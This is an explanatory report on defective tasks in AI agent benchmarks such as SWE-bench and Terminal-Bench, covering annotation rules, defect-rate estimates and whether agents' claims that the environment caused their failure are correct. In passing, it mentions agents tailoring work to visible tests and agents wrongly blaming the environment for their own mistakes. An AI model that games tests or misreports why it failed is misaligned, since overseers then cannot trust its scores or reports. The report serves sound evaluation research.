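# How often agent benchmark tasks are defective, and how often an agent that blames the environment is right

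## Defective tasks and claims that the environment is to blame

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and takes many steps to complete an assignment. Developers measure agents with benchmarks, collections of tasks that software sets up, runs and grades without human review. The scores influence decisions about which models to deploy, but they are reliable only if the tasks are sound. A task is defective if, for example, its test rejects correct work or its environment prevents any correct program from running.

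An agent that fails a task may report that the task was at fault, whether or not the task is defective. There is good reason not to dismiss these reports without checking them. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a review of SWE-bench, a benchmark of software bug fixes, in which the company discarded 68.3% of the tasks it sampled, using a filter it called probably overzealous. But even a high rate of defective tasks would not show that a particular report is correct.

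### The parts of a task and what happens in one run

A task is a small package of files. Harbor, a framework for running agents in isolated environments, defines a task as an instruction, an environment and a test script. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) add a reference solution and resource limits to this definition, and compare a task to a timed exam. They audited Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work.

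The instruction describes the job in ordinary language. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long command-line jobs, it is the only specification the agent sees. The environment image is a stored file system with the software and data for the job. The hidden tests are the programs that decide the grade. The reference solution is a known-correct answer from the task's author; some sources call it the gold patch or the oracle. The limits cap time, memory and processors. A sample configuration in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows the agent 30 minutes, two processors and 4 GB of memory.

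A benchmark run uses two pieces of software besides these files. The grading harness builds the environment, runs the tests and records the grade. The agent scaffold gives the model its tools and runs it in a loop. Many writers call both "the harness", but Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the first the evaluation harness and the second the agent harness.

A run begins when the harness starts a container, an isolated copy of the image that behaves like a small separate computer. The scaffold passes the instruction to the model, which issues commands, reads the output and edits files until it stops or the time runs out. The tests enter the container only after that. In the format that *Meta-Task* (2026) describes, the harness attaches a directory of tests, runs them, and writes 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure into a text file. An agent that runs out of time may still get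 a grade for the work it left behind. Buchanan and colleagues found that 11.8% of the timed-out runs they graded passed.

Task authors hide the tests from the agent because an agent that could read them could tailor its work to passing them instead of doing the task. Authors sometimes copy the tests into the container image by mistake. According to Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench*, the newer task format is designed to prevent this.

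### One invented task and five ways to break it

Suppose a task has this instruction: "The file /data/orders.csv lists a shop's orders and refunds. Work out net sales for each month, round to whole euros, and save the result as a CSV file in /app." The hidden test opens the results file and compares each month's figure with the known total.

Suppose a test opens /app/monthly.csv, but the instruction doesn't name the file. An agent that saves correct figures as /app/totals.csv gets a 0. This instruction is underspecified because it omits something that the tests require and that a competent reader could not infer. Anthropic reports an unstated file path like this from an audit of Terminal-Bench. Bug-fixing benchmarks have a similar defect. In one task that OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`,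 a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a working fix under any other name crashes the tests. Auditors usually call this an overly strict test, one that demands an implementation detail the instruction never states. The two labels are hard to separate, and Buchanan and colleagues classify both as a mismatch between instruction and verification.

An instruction that contradicts the test is worse than one that omits a requirement, because an agent can fail by following it and pass by ignoring it. This happens if the instruction calls for whole euros but the test compares totals to the cent. According to Anthropic, METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, found several tasks in its own collection that told agents to reach a stated score but required them to exceed it to pass. Tu and colleagues found a scientific task that asked for drugs in SMILES, a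 text notation for molecules, while the evaluation script searched for drug names.

Suppose the instruction also requires the agent to run a supplied script, clean.py, which needs the Python library pandas. The image lacks pandas and the container has no network connection, so no honest solution can work. A task that worked at release can also break later, which is called task drift. For example, the image might install the newest pandas each time the harness builds it, and a new version might lack a function that clean.py calls.

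Memory limits break tasks in a less obvious way. If the orders take up 3 GB once loaded and the limit is 2 GB, the system kills the program partway through, even if it is the reference solution. When Buchanan and colleagues found such limits, they raised them to at least one and a half times the memory the reference solution needed.

The last fault instead lets an agent pass when it should fail. If the test checks only whether /app/monthly.csv exists, and the image already contains an empty template with that name, an agent that does nothing gets a 1. Something similar happened in the Terminal-Bench task overfull-hbox, where a faulty build left the tests with no correct answer to compare against. After Buchanan and colleagues repaired the task, the pass rate across agents fell from 53.3% to 36.7%.

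An obvious safeguard is to run the reference solution and see whether it passes. That catches the missing library and the memory limit. It doesn't catch the missing file name, because the author's solution already uses the name the tests expect. Tu and colleagues think much of the trouble arises because people who build benchmarks anchor on their own implementation and take its choices to be self-evident. Running the reference solution also doesn't reveal a test so weak that everything passes. SWE-bench partly guards against that, since each of its tasks includes tests that must fail on the unrepaired code.

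### False rejection and false acceptance

The missing file name, the contradiction, the absent library and the low memory limit all cause false rejection, in which a correct solution gets a failing grade. This includes a correct program that the environment kept from running. The test that passes an empty template causes false acceptance, in which a wrong or incomplete solution gets a passing grade. Both are task defects because the grade does not match the correctness of the work.

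An environment claim is an agent's statement that it failed because of the task, its tests or its environment. Only false rejection can make such a claim true. False acceptance passes incorrect work, so it can't cause a failure. An agent may correctly report that a test is too lenient, and maintainers would want to know, but if the agent failed that test, the leniency was not the reason. If an audit counts both kinds of defect, its total is therefore higher than the number of tasks that could excuse a failure.

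### Three questions about one claim

When an agent blames the task for a failure, a judge has to decide whether the task has a defect, whether that defect caused the failure, and whether it is the defect the agent named.

In another version of the sales task, the unstated file name is the only fault. There is no clean.py, and the container still has no network connection. An agent tries to download pandas, fails, and uses Python's built-in tools instead, which are enough for the job. It happens to save its results as monthly.csv, but it adds the refunds instead of subtracting them, so the totals are wrong and the grade is 0. In its closing message, the agent writes that the environment is broken because the blocked download kept it from finishing.

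The task is defective, since most agents would have no way to come up with the right file name. But this agent did come up with it, so the refunds caused its failure, not the defect. The blocked download is not a defect, because the task doesn't require a download. A judge who checked only whether the task was on a list of defective tasks would still mark the agent's claim as correct.

One way to test whether a defect caused a failure is to repair the task and grade the same work again. Correct totals in a file called totals.csv would now pass, so the defect caused that failure. The wrong totals fail before and after the repair. If an agent gets both the refunds and the file name wrong, its work still fails once the repaired test reads the right file, although the defect would have made a correct answer fail too.

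An agent can point to a real crash and still be wrong about why it failed to solve the task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, with the same model and tasks. Under the strictest setting, the system killed a container as soon as it exceeded its resource allowance, and 5.8% of runs ended in infrastructure errors. Tripling the allowance cut errors to 2.1%, but the change in success rate was within the noise, so most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway.

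Repairing a defective task doesn't always raise its pass rate. In the comparison by Buchanan and colleagues, the average pass rate on one programming puzzle, polyglot-c-py, rose from 5% to 80% after the repair, so the defect was almost certainly what had been stopping the agents. But the rate fell from 6.7% to 1.7% on make-doom-for-mips and from 5.0% to 3.3% on train-fasttext. Both tasks had real defects, yet agents nearly always failed the repaired versions too. Because the comparison used new runs instead of regrading old ones, it can't show what caused any single failure. Agents also sometimes pass defective tasks. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible, and takes this as a sign that the model had seen the answers in training.

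Identifying a task's defects correctly is hard even with access to its files. Tu and colleagues asked five language models to find defects in ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific data analysis, and gave them its instructions, reference solutions, evaluation scripts and environment details. On tasks with defects that the benchmark's creators later confirmed, 41% to 58% of a model's findings, depending on the model, at least partly matched a confirmed defect. Some of the other findings may be real but unconfirmed defects, so the share that were correct could be higher. However, these models could read the grading code, which an agent working on a task usually can't.

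### What the agent can see

An agent sees the instruction, the files in the container and the output of its own commands, so it can tell when a download fails or the system kills its program. It cannot see that the hidden test checks for monthly.csv, or see the import error over `get_annotation`, which occurs after the agent has stopped. In the first case, it can at best notice that the instruction gives no file name and suspect a problem.

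Agents' complaints and auditors' findings may be about different things. The most common fault among the Terminal-Bench tasks that Buchanan and colleagues repaired was a mismatch between instruction and tests, which an agent working on the task mostly cannot detect. The obstacles an agent does run into are often not defects. For example, a visible test in the repository may have been failing before the agent started and not count toward the grade, or a network block may be a deliberate rule.

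The Terminal-Bench task bn-fit-modify, which involves fitting a statistical model, shows why it can be hard to judge an agent's claim that the environment is to blame. Some AI models begin by installing the usual Python data-science libraries. Anthropic found that under tight memory limits, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch with the standard library, which takes less memory. An agent that reports "I ran out of memory during installation" has described the event accurately, but the crash alone doesn't show whether the limit is a defect. That depends on whether a correct solution fits within the limit.

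### The rates

"How often the task is wrong" can mean several different percentages. For example, in a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks, an audit finds 12 defective. An agent attempts each task once and fails 20, 6 of them because of a defect. The agent blames the task for 8 of its failures. In 6 of those 8 cases the task had some defect, in 5 a defect caused the failure, and in 4 the agent also correctly identified that defect.

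| Rate | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Defect rate | Share of all tasks that an audit counts as defective, under a stated criterion | 12 of 100, or 12% |
| Defect share of failures | Share of failed runs in which a defect, not the agent's work, was the cause | 6 of 20, or 30% |
| Precision of claims | Share of environment claims that are accurate | 5 of 8, or 63%, if "accurate" means that a defect caused the failure |
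| Hit rate | How often the agent makes an environment claim when a defect did block it | 5 of 6, or 83% |
| False-alarm rate | How often the agent makes an environment claim when it failed and no defect was the cause | 3 of 14, or 21% |

Defective tasks can account for a much larger share of an agent's failures than of the benchmark's tasks, because correct solutions that are wrongly rejected count as failures, while sound tasks that the agent solves do not. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the most likely explanation is a broken task.

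Precision depends on how strictly the claims are judged. For the same eight claims, it is 75% if a claim counts as correct whenever the task had some defect, and 50% if the agent must also name the right defect. The 63% figure follows by Bayes' rule from the share of failures that involve a defect, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, so the defect rate alone does not determine it.

Buchanan and colleagues ran their AI-assisted audit on 34 tasks from a second collection, Harbor-Index. The audit raised 14 flags for tasks that might be defective, and people who reviewed the tasks by hand confirmed 12 of them, a precision of 86%. This figure does not measure how often agents are right when they blame the environment, because the review established whether the tasks were defective but not whether any defect had made an agent fail.

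## The 2024 re-annotation of SWE-bench

OpenAI's figure of 68.3% comes from *SWE-bench*, a benchmark that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) assembled from work that open-source programmers had already finished. Most of the defects that reviewers later flagged arose because nobody had written the tasks to test an AI agent.

### From a pull request to a task

On GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, someone who finds a bug or wants a new feature opens an issue, a short text describing it. A programmer with a fix submits a pull request, a bundle of proposed changes, and the project's maintainers merge it if they accept it. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They turned each of these into a task, with the issue text as the instruction,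 the code before the change as the starting point, the changes to test files as the hidden tests, and the remaining changes as the reference solution.

Jimenez and colleagues then ran the tests before and after applying the reference solution. Fail-to-pass tests fail before it and pass after it, and they check that the bug is gone. Pass-to-pass tests pass both times and check that the fix broke nothing else. An agent's work has to pass both kinds. They dropped candidates that had no fail-to-pass test or failed to install or run, which left 2,294 tasks. In 60% of these, only one fail-to-pass test checks whether the bug is fixed.

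This procedure takes little effort and uses real problems. But the programmer wrote the tests to protect one particular fix against later changes, not to grade fixes by people who had never seen it. The tests may check a function name, the wording of a message, or a design decision that the developers settled while discussing the pull request, so an equally good fix for the same bug can fail.

Jimenez and colleagues foresaw part of this problem and removed any task whose first test run produced an error typical of a missing name, because its tests probably called something that only the reference solution defines. The filter missed some cases, including the `get_annotation` task described earlier. It also covers only names, so it doesn't catch a test that checks the wording of a message, which fails on the unrepaired code just as a sound fail-to-pass test does.

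### A warning that nobody asked for

The task scikit-learn-14520 has a test that checks something very different from what its issue describes. In the issue, a user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, reports that a text-processing tool, TfidfVectorizer, accepts a `copy` setting but ignores it, always behaving as if `copy` were off. The user ends by asking whether they have missed something.

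An agent could make the code obey the `copy` setting, remove the setting, or document that it has no effect. The scikit-learn developers instead deprecated it, so the library now warns users that a later version will drop it. The hidden test turns `copy` on and passes only if a deprecation warning appears with specific text beginning "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22". According to OpenAI, the developers arrived at this message after some discussion in the pull request, which the agent cannot read.

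An agent fails the test if it makes the setting work, because its code then doesn't need to issue a warning. An agent that guesses that the developers wanted a deprecation also fails unless it matches their exact wording, including the version numbers. The underspecified instruction and overly strict test together make the task nearly impossible.

### What the annotators judged

To find out how common such tasks were, OpenAI hired 93 software developers with Python experience to review 1,699 tasks chosen at random from SWE-bench's 2,294. Three developers labelled each task separately. Applicants had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled. The developers were not necessarily experts in the projects they judged, but they had time to get to know the code.

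The annotators read the issue, the reference solution and the tests, but were told not to follow links or read the discussion below the issue, because an agent sees neither. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* define four severity levels for each of two questions.

| Level | Is the issue clear enough? | Do the tests accept all reasonable solutions? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a solution must do | Yes, all of them |
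| 1 | Some gaps, but one sensible reading | Most, though unusual ones may fail |
| 2 | Vague, and unclear what would count as success | The tests work, but some perfectly reasonable solutions may fail |
| 3 | Almost impossible to understand without more information | No, they are too narrow or too broad, or check something other than the issue |

The instructions give scikit-learn-14520 as an example of a task whose issue is rated level 2 and whose tests are rated level 3. Annotators could also report any other major problem.

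OpenAI took the most severe of the three annotators' labels on each question as final, and removed every task with a 2 or 3 on either question. A single annotator could therefore get a task removed even if the other two disagreed.

Under this rule, 38.3% of the tasks counted as underspecified and 61.1% as having tests that might reject valid solutions. After also counting the other problems, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks (about 1,160), leaving about 540. It published 500 of these as SWE-bench Verified, keeping as many of the longer tasks as possible and choosing the rest at random.

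The two kinds of flag overlap heavily. Annotators flagged 38.3% of the tasks as underspecified and 61.1% as having suspect tests, but no more than 68.3% had either flag, so at least 31.1% had both. This means at least four in five of the tasks flagged as underspecified were also flagged for their tests. Such overlap is to be expected, because a vague issue allows many solutions and the tests were written around one of them.

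The headline rates mostly measure false rejection and barely cover broken environments. OpenAI had also found that unreliable environments made valid solutions fail, but it addressed this with a new container-based grading harness rather than the annotators' two questions. Annotators recorded tests that let wrong solutions pass only if they chose to mention them under other problems.

### Why 68.3% is a poor base rate

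The 68.3% figure has two problems as a starting probability that an agent is right to blame the tests, even before considering what caused the failure.

The threshold for inclusion in the 68.3% groups together tasks with defects of different severity. A level 2 label on the tests means that some reasonable solutions may fail, though others, perhaps most, would still pass. The 68.3% includes tasks with that label as well as scikit-learn-14520, where almost no solution passes.

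The other is the rule for combining labels. OpenAI accepts that this rule removes more sound tasks than necessary. If each of the three annotators independently flags a sound task by mistake with probability f, the rule keeps the task only if none of them flags it, so the chance of removing it is 1 − (1 − f)³.

| One annotator wrongly flags | Removed if any one flags | Removed if at least two flag |
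|---|---|---|
| 5% of sound tasks | 14% | 1% |
| 10% | 27% | 3% |
| 20% | 49% | 10% |

The true defect rate can also be estimated from the removal rate, assuming that the three annotators together catch every real defect. A removal rate of 68.3% would then correspond to a true defect rate of 57% if each annotator wrongly flags 10% of sound tasks, and 38% if each wrongly flags 20%. If each wrongly flags 32%, a benchmark with no defects would have the same removal rate.

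Annotators probably don't err independently, since a confusing task may mislead all three. Shared mistakes remove fewer sound tasks than the table suggests. If each annotator had an error rate of 10%, between 10% and 27% of sound tasks would be wrongly removed.

### How much the annotators agreed

OpenAI published the individual labels, so others could check how well the annotators agreed. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) reduced the four levels to two, keep or remove, and computed Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Alpha was 0.41 for the tests and 0.24 for the clarity of the issue (0.21 elsewhere in the same paper). The usual minimum for relying on such labels is about 0.67.

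Poor training does not seem to explain the low agreement. Experienced programmers disagree about whether a solution nobody has written yet would count as reasonable. Oliva and colleagues had seven researchers, each with at least three years of professional programming experience, apply the same rubric to 840 tasks from a similar collection. After a week of calibration, seven weeks of labelling and about 882 hours of work, their agreement was just as low. It was lowest on test quality in a project that none of them knew well.

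*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) presents an automated tool for judging task quality. To get reliable examples, its developers used the same labels as OpenAI but kept only those on which all three annotators agreed. All three judged 61 of the 1,699 tasks (3.6%) underspecified and 321 (18.9%) inadequately tested, compared with 38.3% and 61.1% under OpenAI's rule. When at least one annotator judged a task underspecified, the other two both agreed less than a tenth of the time.

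These counts also rule out a benchmark with no defects. If every task were sound and each annotator independently flagged 32% of them, all three would flag the same task about 3% of the time, rather than the observed 18.9%.

A majority vote would be the natural compromise. Oliva and colleagues used one to get reference labels for 110 tasks, but give no removal rate for it. An estimate from the published numbers is that it would remove about 38% of tasks because of their tests. Alpha equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the share of annotator pairs that disagree and Dₑ is the share expected by chance. For the tests, about 717 tasks had a split vote, and in a split vote two of the three pairs disagree, so Dₒ is 717/1,699 × 2/3, or 0.28. With an alpha of 0.41, Dₑ must be about 0.48. Chance disagreement is 2p(1 − p) when annotators flag a share p of tasks, which makes p about 39%, or about 2,000 flags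 among the 5,097 labels. The 321 tasks that all three annotators flagged account for 963 of those flags. The remaining 1,037 belong to the 717 split tasks, which have one or two flags each, so about 320 of them have two. Two or more annotators therefore flagged the tests of about 640 tasks.

| Flags needed to remove a task | Underspecified issue | Inadequate tests | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 38.3% | 61.1% | 68.3%, including other problems |
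| Two of three (estimate) | 12–14% | 35–41% | 35–55% |
| All three | 3.6% | 18.9% | 19–22% |

The middle row gives ranges because the reported alphas are rounded and clarity has two of them. The range in the last column is wide because the overlap under a majority rule is unknown, though the heavy overlap under OpenAI's rule suggests that the true value is in the lower half.

The same labels give a defect rate of about a fifth, two fifths or two thirds, depending only on how many annotators have to agree.

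A lone flag may still be right. OpenAI adopted its rule because a reviewer can easily overlook a problem, and one careful annotator may well see what two others missed. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* provides some evidence for this. It re-examined the unanimous labels and removed another 148 tasks from the test-quality set. The review targeted tasks that all three annotators had passed even though the tests require an exact error message that the issue never gives, and it also dropped tasks on which the paper's own two reviewers could not agree. If most of those 148 are real defects, even OpenAI's strict rule missed some.

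Their published example is less convincing than the number. A test for the web framework Django expects the line "manage.py subparser foo: error: argument bar: invalid int value: 'twelve'". Python's command-line parser generates that line, so a correct fix would probably produce it without the agent having to guess the wording. The original annotators may have been right to accept this test.

OpenAI's rule makes more sense as a way of selecting tasks. OpenAI wanted 500 tasks it could trust and had 1,699 to choose from, so it lost little by discarding sound ones. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) made the same choice, adapting the rubric for three AI judges and keeping a task only if all three rated its description adequate. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), a benchmark in several programming languages, followed OpenAI's guidelines but had two annotators reconcile their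 answers into one agreed label. It removed 34% of its 2,456 candidates, compared with OpenAI's 68.3%, but the voting rule may not explain the whole gap because the languages and cut-offs also differ. Still, the removal rate from any of these filters depends on how cautious the builders were as well as how bad the tasks are.

### What the rise in GPT-4o's score shows

OpenAI's second line of evidence came from agents' scores. In August 2024, when the best agents solved about 20% of SWE-bench, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 16% of the full benchmark and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Both figures come from the same scaffold, Agentless. That matters because GPT-4o solved only 23% of the 500 Verified tasks with another scaffold (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*).

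A score can double because the filter removed impossible tasks or because it removed hard ones. OpenAI tried to distinguish the two using the annotators' estimates of how long each fix would take an experienced engineer. If the new set just had a larger share of easy tasks, the success rate at each difficulty level would stay the same. This is roughly what happened with SWE-bench Lite, an earlier subset chosen to be easier. With SWE-bench Verified, the scaffolds' average success rate rose within the difficulty bands, most clearly in the two easiest, which hold the most tasks.

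This is good evidence that the removed tasks were harder to pass than their estimated difficulty suggests, but weaker evidence that they were unfair. Annotators had to estimate the time a task would take as if someone had already cleared up any ambiguity in the issue. A vague task with a short fix would therefore fall in an easy band, even if working out what the user wanted was most of the work. Removing it raises the score in that band whether or not its tests reject valid solutions.

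The scores also can't show how many sound tasks the filter removed. With every defective task gone, GPT-4o's expected score would have been the same whether OpenAI kept all the sound tasks or only a random half of them.

GPT-4o's scores also give a rough estimate of how often it solved the removed tasks. If it solved 33.2% of the 31.7% of tasks that survived, those tasks contributed 10.5 points to its 16% score on the full benchmark. The other 5.5 points must have come from the removed tasks, which implies a success rate of about 8% on them. The estimate is rough because the 500 published tasks are not a perfectly random sample of the survivors, and because part of the rise could come from the new grading harness if the older score predates it. The rate is still well above zero, presumably because some of the removed tasks were sound and others had tests that reject only some valid solutions.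 GPT-4o may also have seen some of the fixes in training, since the pull requests are public. If every success had come from a sound task as easy as the survivors, about a quarter of the removed tasks would have been sound, and the true defect rate would be near 50%. If the sound tasks among them were harder than the survivors, the share of sound tasks would be larger.

The filter was strict, but some flawed tasks remained in the benchmark. Brand and Denain examined 40 of the tasks that none of five leading agents had solved, judged 14 of them invalid, and estimated that 5% to 10% of all 500 were flawed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

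## The 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 the best scores on SWE-bench Verified were rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the tasks that models still failed were too hard for them or defective. In February it published an audit of the benchmark, which it had filtered in 2024.

### Which tasks OpenAI checked

OpenAI ran its model o3 on the benchmark 64 times and selected 138 of the 500 tasks, those that o3 did not solve consistently. OpenAI gives no cut-off for "consistently", so the 138 may include tasks that o3 solved in many runs as well as tasks it never solved. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently. When an engineer flagged a problem, another team checked the flag, a step the 2024 filter did not have. OpenAI does not report how many flags the second team rejected.

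The reviewers found material defects in at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks. By OpenAI's account, these defects made a task extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. The percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks:

| Defect | Share of the 138 audited tasks | Number of tasks | Share of all 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
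| Tests of functions that the description never mentions | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

All 82 tasks had passed the strict 2024 filter, so about one in six of the tasks that OpenAI published was still defective.

### One function name and two missing issues

OpenAI's example of an overly strict test is pylint-4551, the task whose tests import `get_annotation`. In the issue, a user reports that pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes, ignores type hints, which state what type a value should have. The user wants an argument written as `a: str = None` to appear in the diagram as `a : String`.

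An agent could add this in several places in the code. The developers put part of their solution in a function named `get_annotation`, and their test file imports that function before any test starts. If an agent chooses another name, none of the tests in that file run. OpenAI concedes that some models might happen to create a function with this name, so the task is not strictly impossible.

The second example, sympy-18199, has tests that cover too much. In the mathematics library sympy, `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` finds numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. If p divides a, then 0 is one of the answers, but according to the issue, the function misses it. For example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should return 0 but does not.

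The developers' pull request fixed this issue and two others about the same function, and also extended the function to composite moduli (values of p that are not prime). The task description contains only the issue about the missing 0, but the tests cover all three issues. OpenAI's models often made the requested repair correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

In both tasks, an agent would see its fix work in its own trials and would most likely report success instead of blaming the tests.

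### Why 59.4% is not the benchmark's defect rate

OpenAI chose the tasks for the audit because o3, a strong model, had trouble solving them. Tests that reject correct work make a task harder to solve, so defective tasks were more likely to end up in the sample. The 59.4% is the defect rate among these hard-to-solve tasks. Applying it to all of SWE-bench Verified assumes that the 362 tasks o3 solved consistently are defective just as often, and nobody audited those.

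If all 362 tasks are sound, the defect rate is 16.4%. The rate is 20% if 5% of them are defective and about 24% if 10% are. The audit alone is not evidence for any one of these values over the others.

Some of the 362 are probably defective too, because a model may guess an unstated detail correctly, or know it from training, and then solve a defective task every time. Tests that are too weak also make a task easier to pass, so an audit that selects tasks by failure tends to miss tests that accept wrong work, though it is a good way to find tests that reject correct work.

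OpenAI found defects in 59.4% of the tasks it audited, but did not report what caused each of o3's failed runs. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), a paper on detecting memorized benchmark answers, also misreads the figure, describing the audit as covering 138 failures by o3, of which test flaws caused 59.4%. The share of tasks that are defective can differ from the share of failures that defects cause. Suppose o3 attempts two tasks 64 times each. It fails the sound task 60 times and the defective one 20 times, because it guesses the required name in the other 44 runs. Half of the tasks are defective, but the defect can explain at most 20 of the 80 failures, or 25%.

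Epoch AI's June 2025 review also started from hard tasks but reached a much lower rate. Brand and Denain judged 14 of their 40 unsolved tasks invalid, or 35%. Applying that rate to the roughly 80 tasks they counted as unsolved by every model gave an error rate of about 6% for the whole benchmark. Including tasks that only one or two submissions had solved raised the estimate to 10%. This calculation counts no defects among tasks that three or more submissions had solved.

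The two audits disagree even about hard tasks. Brand and Denain's 35% comes from only 40 tasks, but its margin of error, from about 22% to 50%, still excludes OpenAI's 59.4%. Their sample should also have contained more defective tasks than OpenAI's, since no leading agent had solved any of them. They also readily called tasks invalid. They meant their judgments to give an upper bound, and counted one task as invalid because its issue mentions negative hours while the tests also check negative minutes. The gap may be mainly due to OpenAI's larger number of reviewers, since six people have more chances to notice an unstated requirement. Whatever the cause, the 82 tasks OpenAI found defective are already more than the 50 that a 10% error rate would allow.

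Epoch AI still cites the estimate of 5% to 10% on its benchmark page. It also leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its computers. For example, a test may need network access, or the project's code may not work with the listed versions of its dependencies. Agents had solved 11 of these 16 tasks at least once elsewhere, so whether such a task is defective depends partly on who runs it. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 but later repaired its setup and used all 500.

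### Passing a task that should be impossible

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. OpenAI doesn't state whether all 31 are among the 82 defective tasks, but if they are, the model solved 38% of the defective tasks.

The task django-14725 shows one way this can happen. Its tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter with this name in about version 4.1 or 4.2, and decided to implement it. The model could have learned this without seeing the benchmark, because Django's release notes are public and list changes made after the date at which the task is set.

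OpenAI also tested directly whether models remembered the tasks. It had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for up to 15 turns on each task. Given only the identifier of a Django task about usernames, Gemini reproduced details of the description and the reference solution, including the new pattern for valid names. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a code comment from the part of the astronomy library astropy that one fix had changed. GPT-5 could see the reference solution while asking, so a separate AI judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much. OpenAI concludes that every model it tested had seen at least some of the tasks, but doesn't say how many.

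This contamination, meaning exposure to benchmark material in training, makes a pass weaker evidence that a task is sound. Auditors often treat a solved task as fair, which is reasonable if the solver knew only what the task provides. But a model that knows what the developers did next can satisfy a requirement that no competent reader could infer. Some of the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently may be defective in this way, and as models learn more of the answers, audits that start from failed tasks will find fewer of the defects.

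A passing grade doesn't show whether the model relied on memory, guessed a conventional name like `get_annotation`, or met a requirement that was easier to infer than the reviewers thought.

A later model's score makes the same problem larger. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document describing its tests of the model, gives an average score of 93.9% on all 500 tasks over five trials, or about 30 failures per trial. Even if every failure was among the 82 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had found extremely difficult or impossible, the model still passed about 50 of them.

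Anthropic tested whether memorization explained the result. An AI auditor compared each solution with the reference solution and estimated how likely the model was to have memorized it. At Anthropic's reference setting, this filter removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three related benchmarks. Claude Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points, and Anthropic concluded that memorization does not explain the improvement. But it considers the results consistent with the model having memorized some of the harder tasks. The check tests the lead over other models, which could remain even if memory helped on most of the 82. It may also miss a solution that is original except for one remembered parameter name.

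### Relaxing the tests and grading again

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, repaired tasks in SWE-bench Verified and regraded agents' failed work on a large scale.

Aggarwal and Hu first used two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to look for tests that require more than the issue does. Each model received the issue and the tests, but not the project's code or the reference solution. It assessed whether the tests would pass every correct fix written by competent developers who know the project and have read the issue. It then rated the tests from 1, if they check what the issue describes, to 4, if they check how a fix is written. Aggarwal and Hu flagged a task only if both models gave it a 3 or a 4.

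On tasks set aside for validation, the judges flagged 100 of the 112 that earlier human audits had found overly strict, and 4 of the 94 that annotators and agents had both treated as fine. These were clear cases, so the judges could be less accurate on borderline tasks. In each of the four apparent mistakes, the judges had found a specific choice that the tests require and the issue leaves open, such as an exact error message, but nearly all leading agents make that choice anyway.

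The judges flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 23%. At least 35 of these are outside OpenAI's 82. The judges flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 public submissions solved, but only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of them solved. A rate measured on hard tasks therefore greatly overstates the rate for the whole benchmark.

On average, the top 30 submissions solved 31% of flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap. Among tasks that annotators expected to take less than 15 minutes, the submissions solved 41% of the flagged ones and 93% of the rest. A single pass is therefore only moderate evidence that a task is sound. At the overall success rates, if a task has a 50% chance of being flagged, one submission's success lowers that chance to 26%.

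The gap could still arise if the judges were picking out tasks that are hard for some other reason. To test this, Aggarwal and Hu collected 2,186 failed patches (the submissions' code changes) from 108 of the flagged tasks. Each patch had failed at least one test for the requested change but had broken no existing behaviour. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 to loosen the tests' requirements only where the issue leaves them open, without showing it any agent's patch. They accepted a relaxed test only if the unrepaired code still failed it, and the reference solution and the patches that had solved the original task passed it.

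The model produced acceptable relaxed tests for 93 tasks and declined to change the other 15 because it judged that their tests matched the issue. Of the 2,186 failed patches, 1,331 (61%) passed when regraded. On flagged tasks that no top submission had solved, 545 of 745 regraded patches passed.

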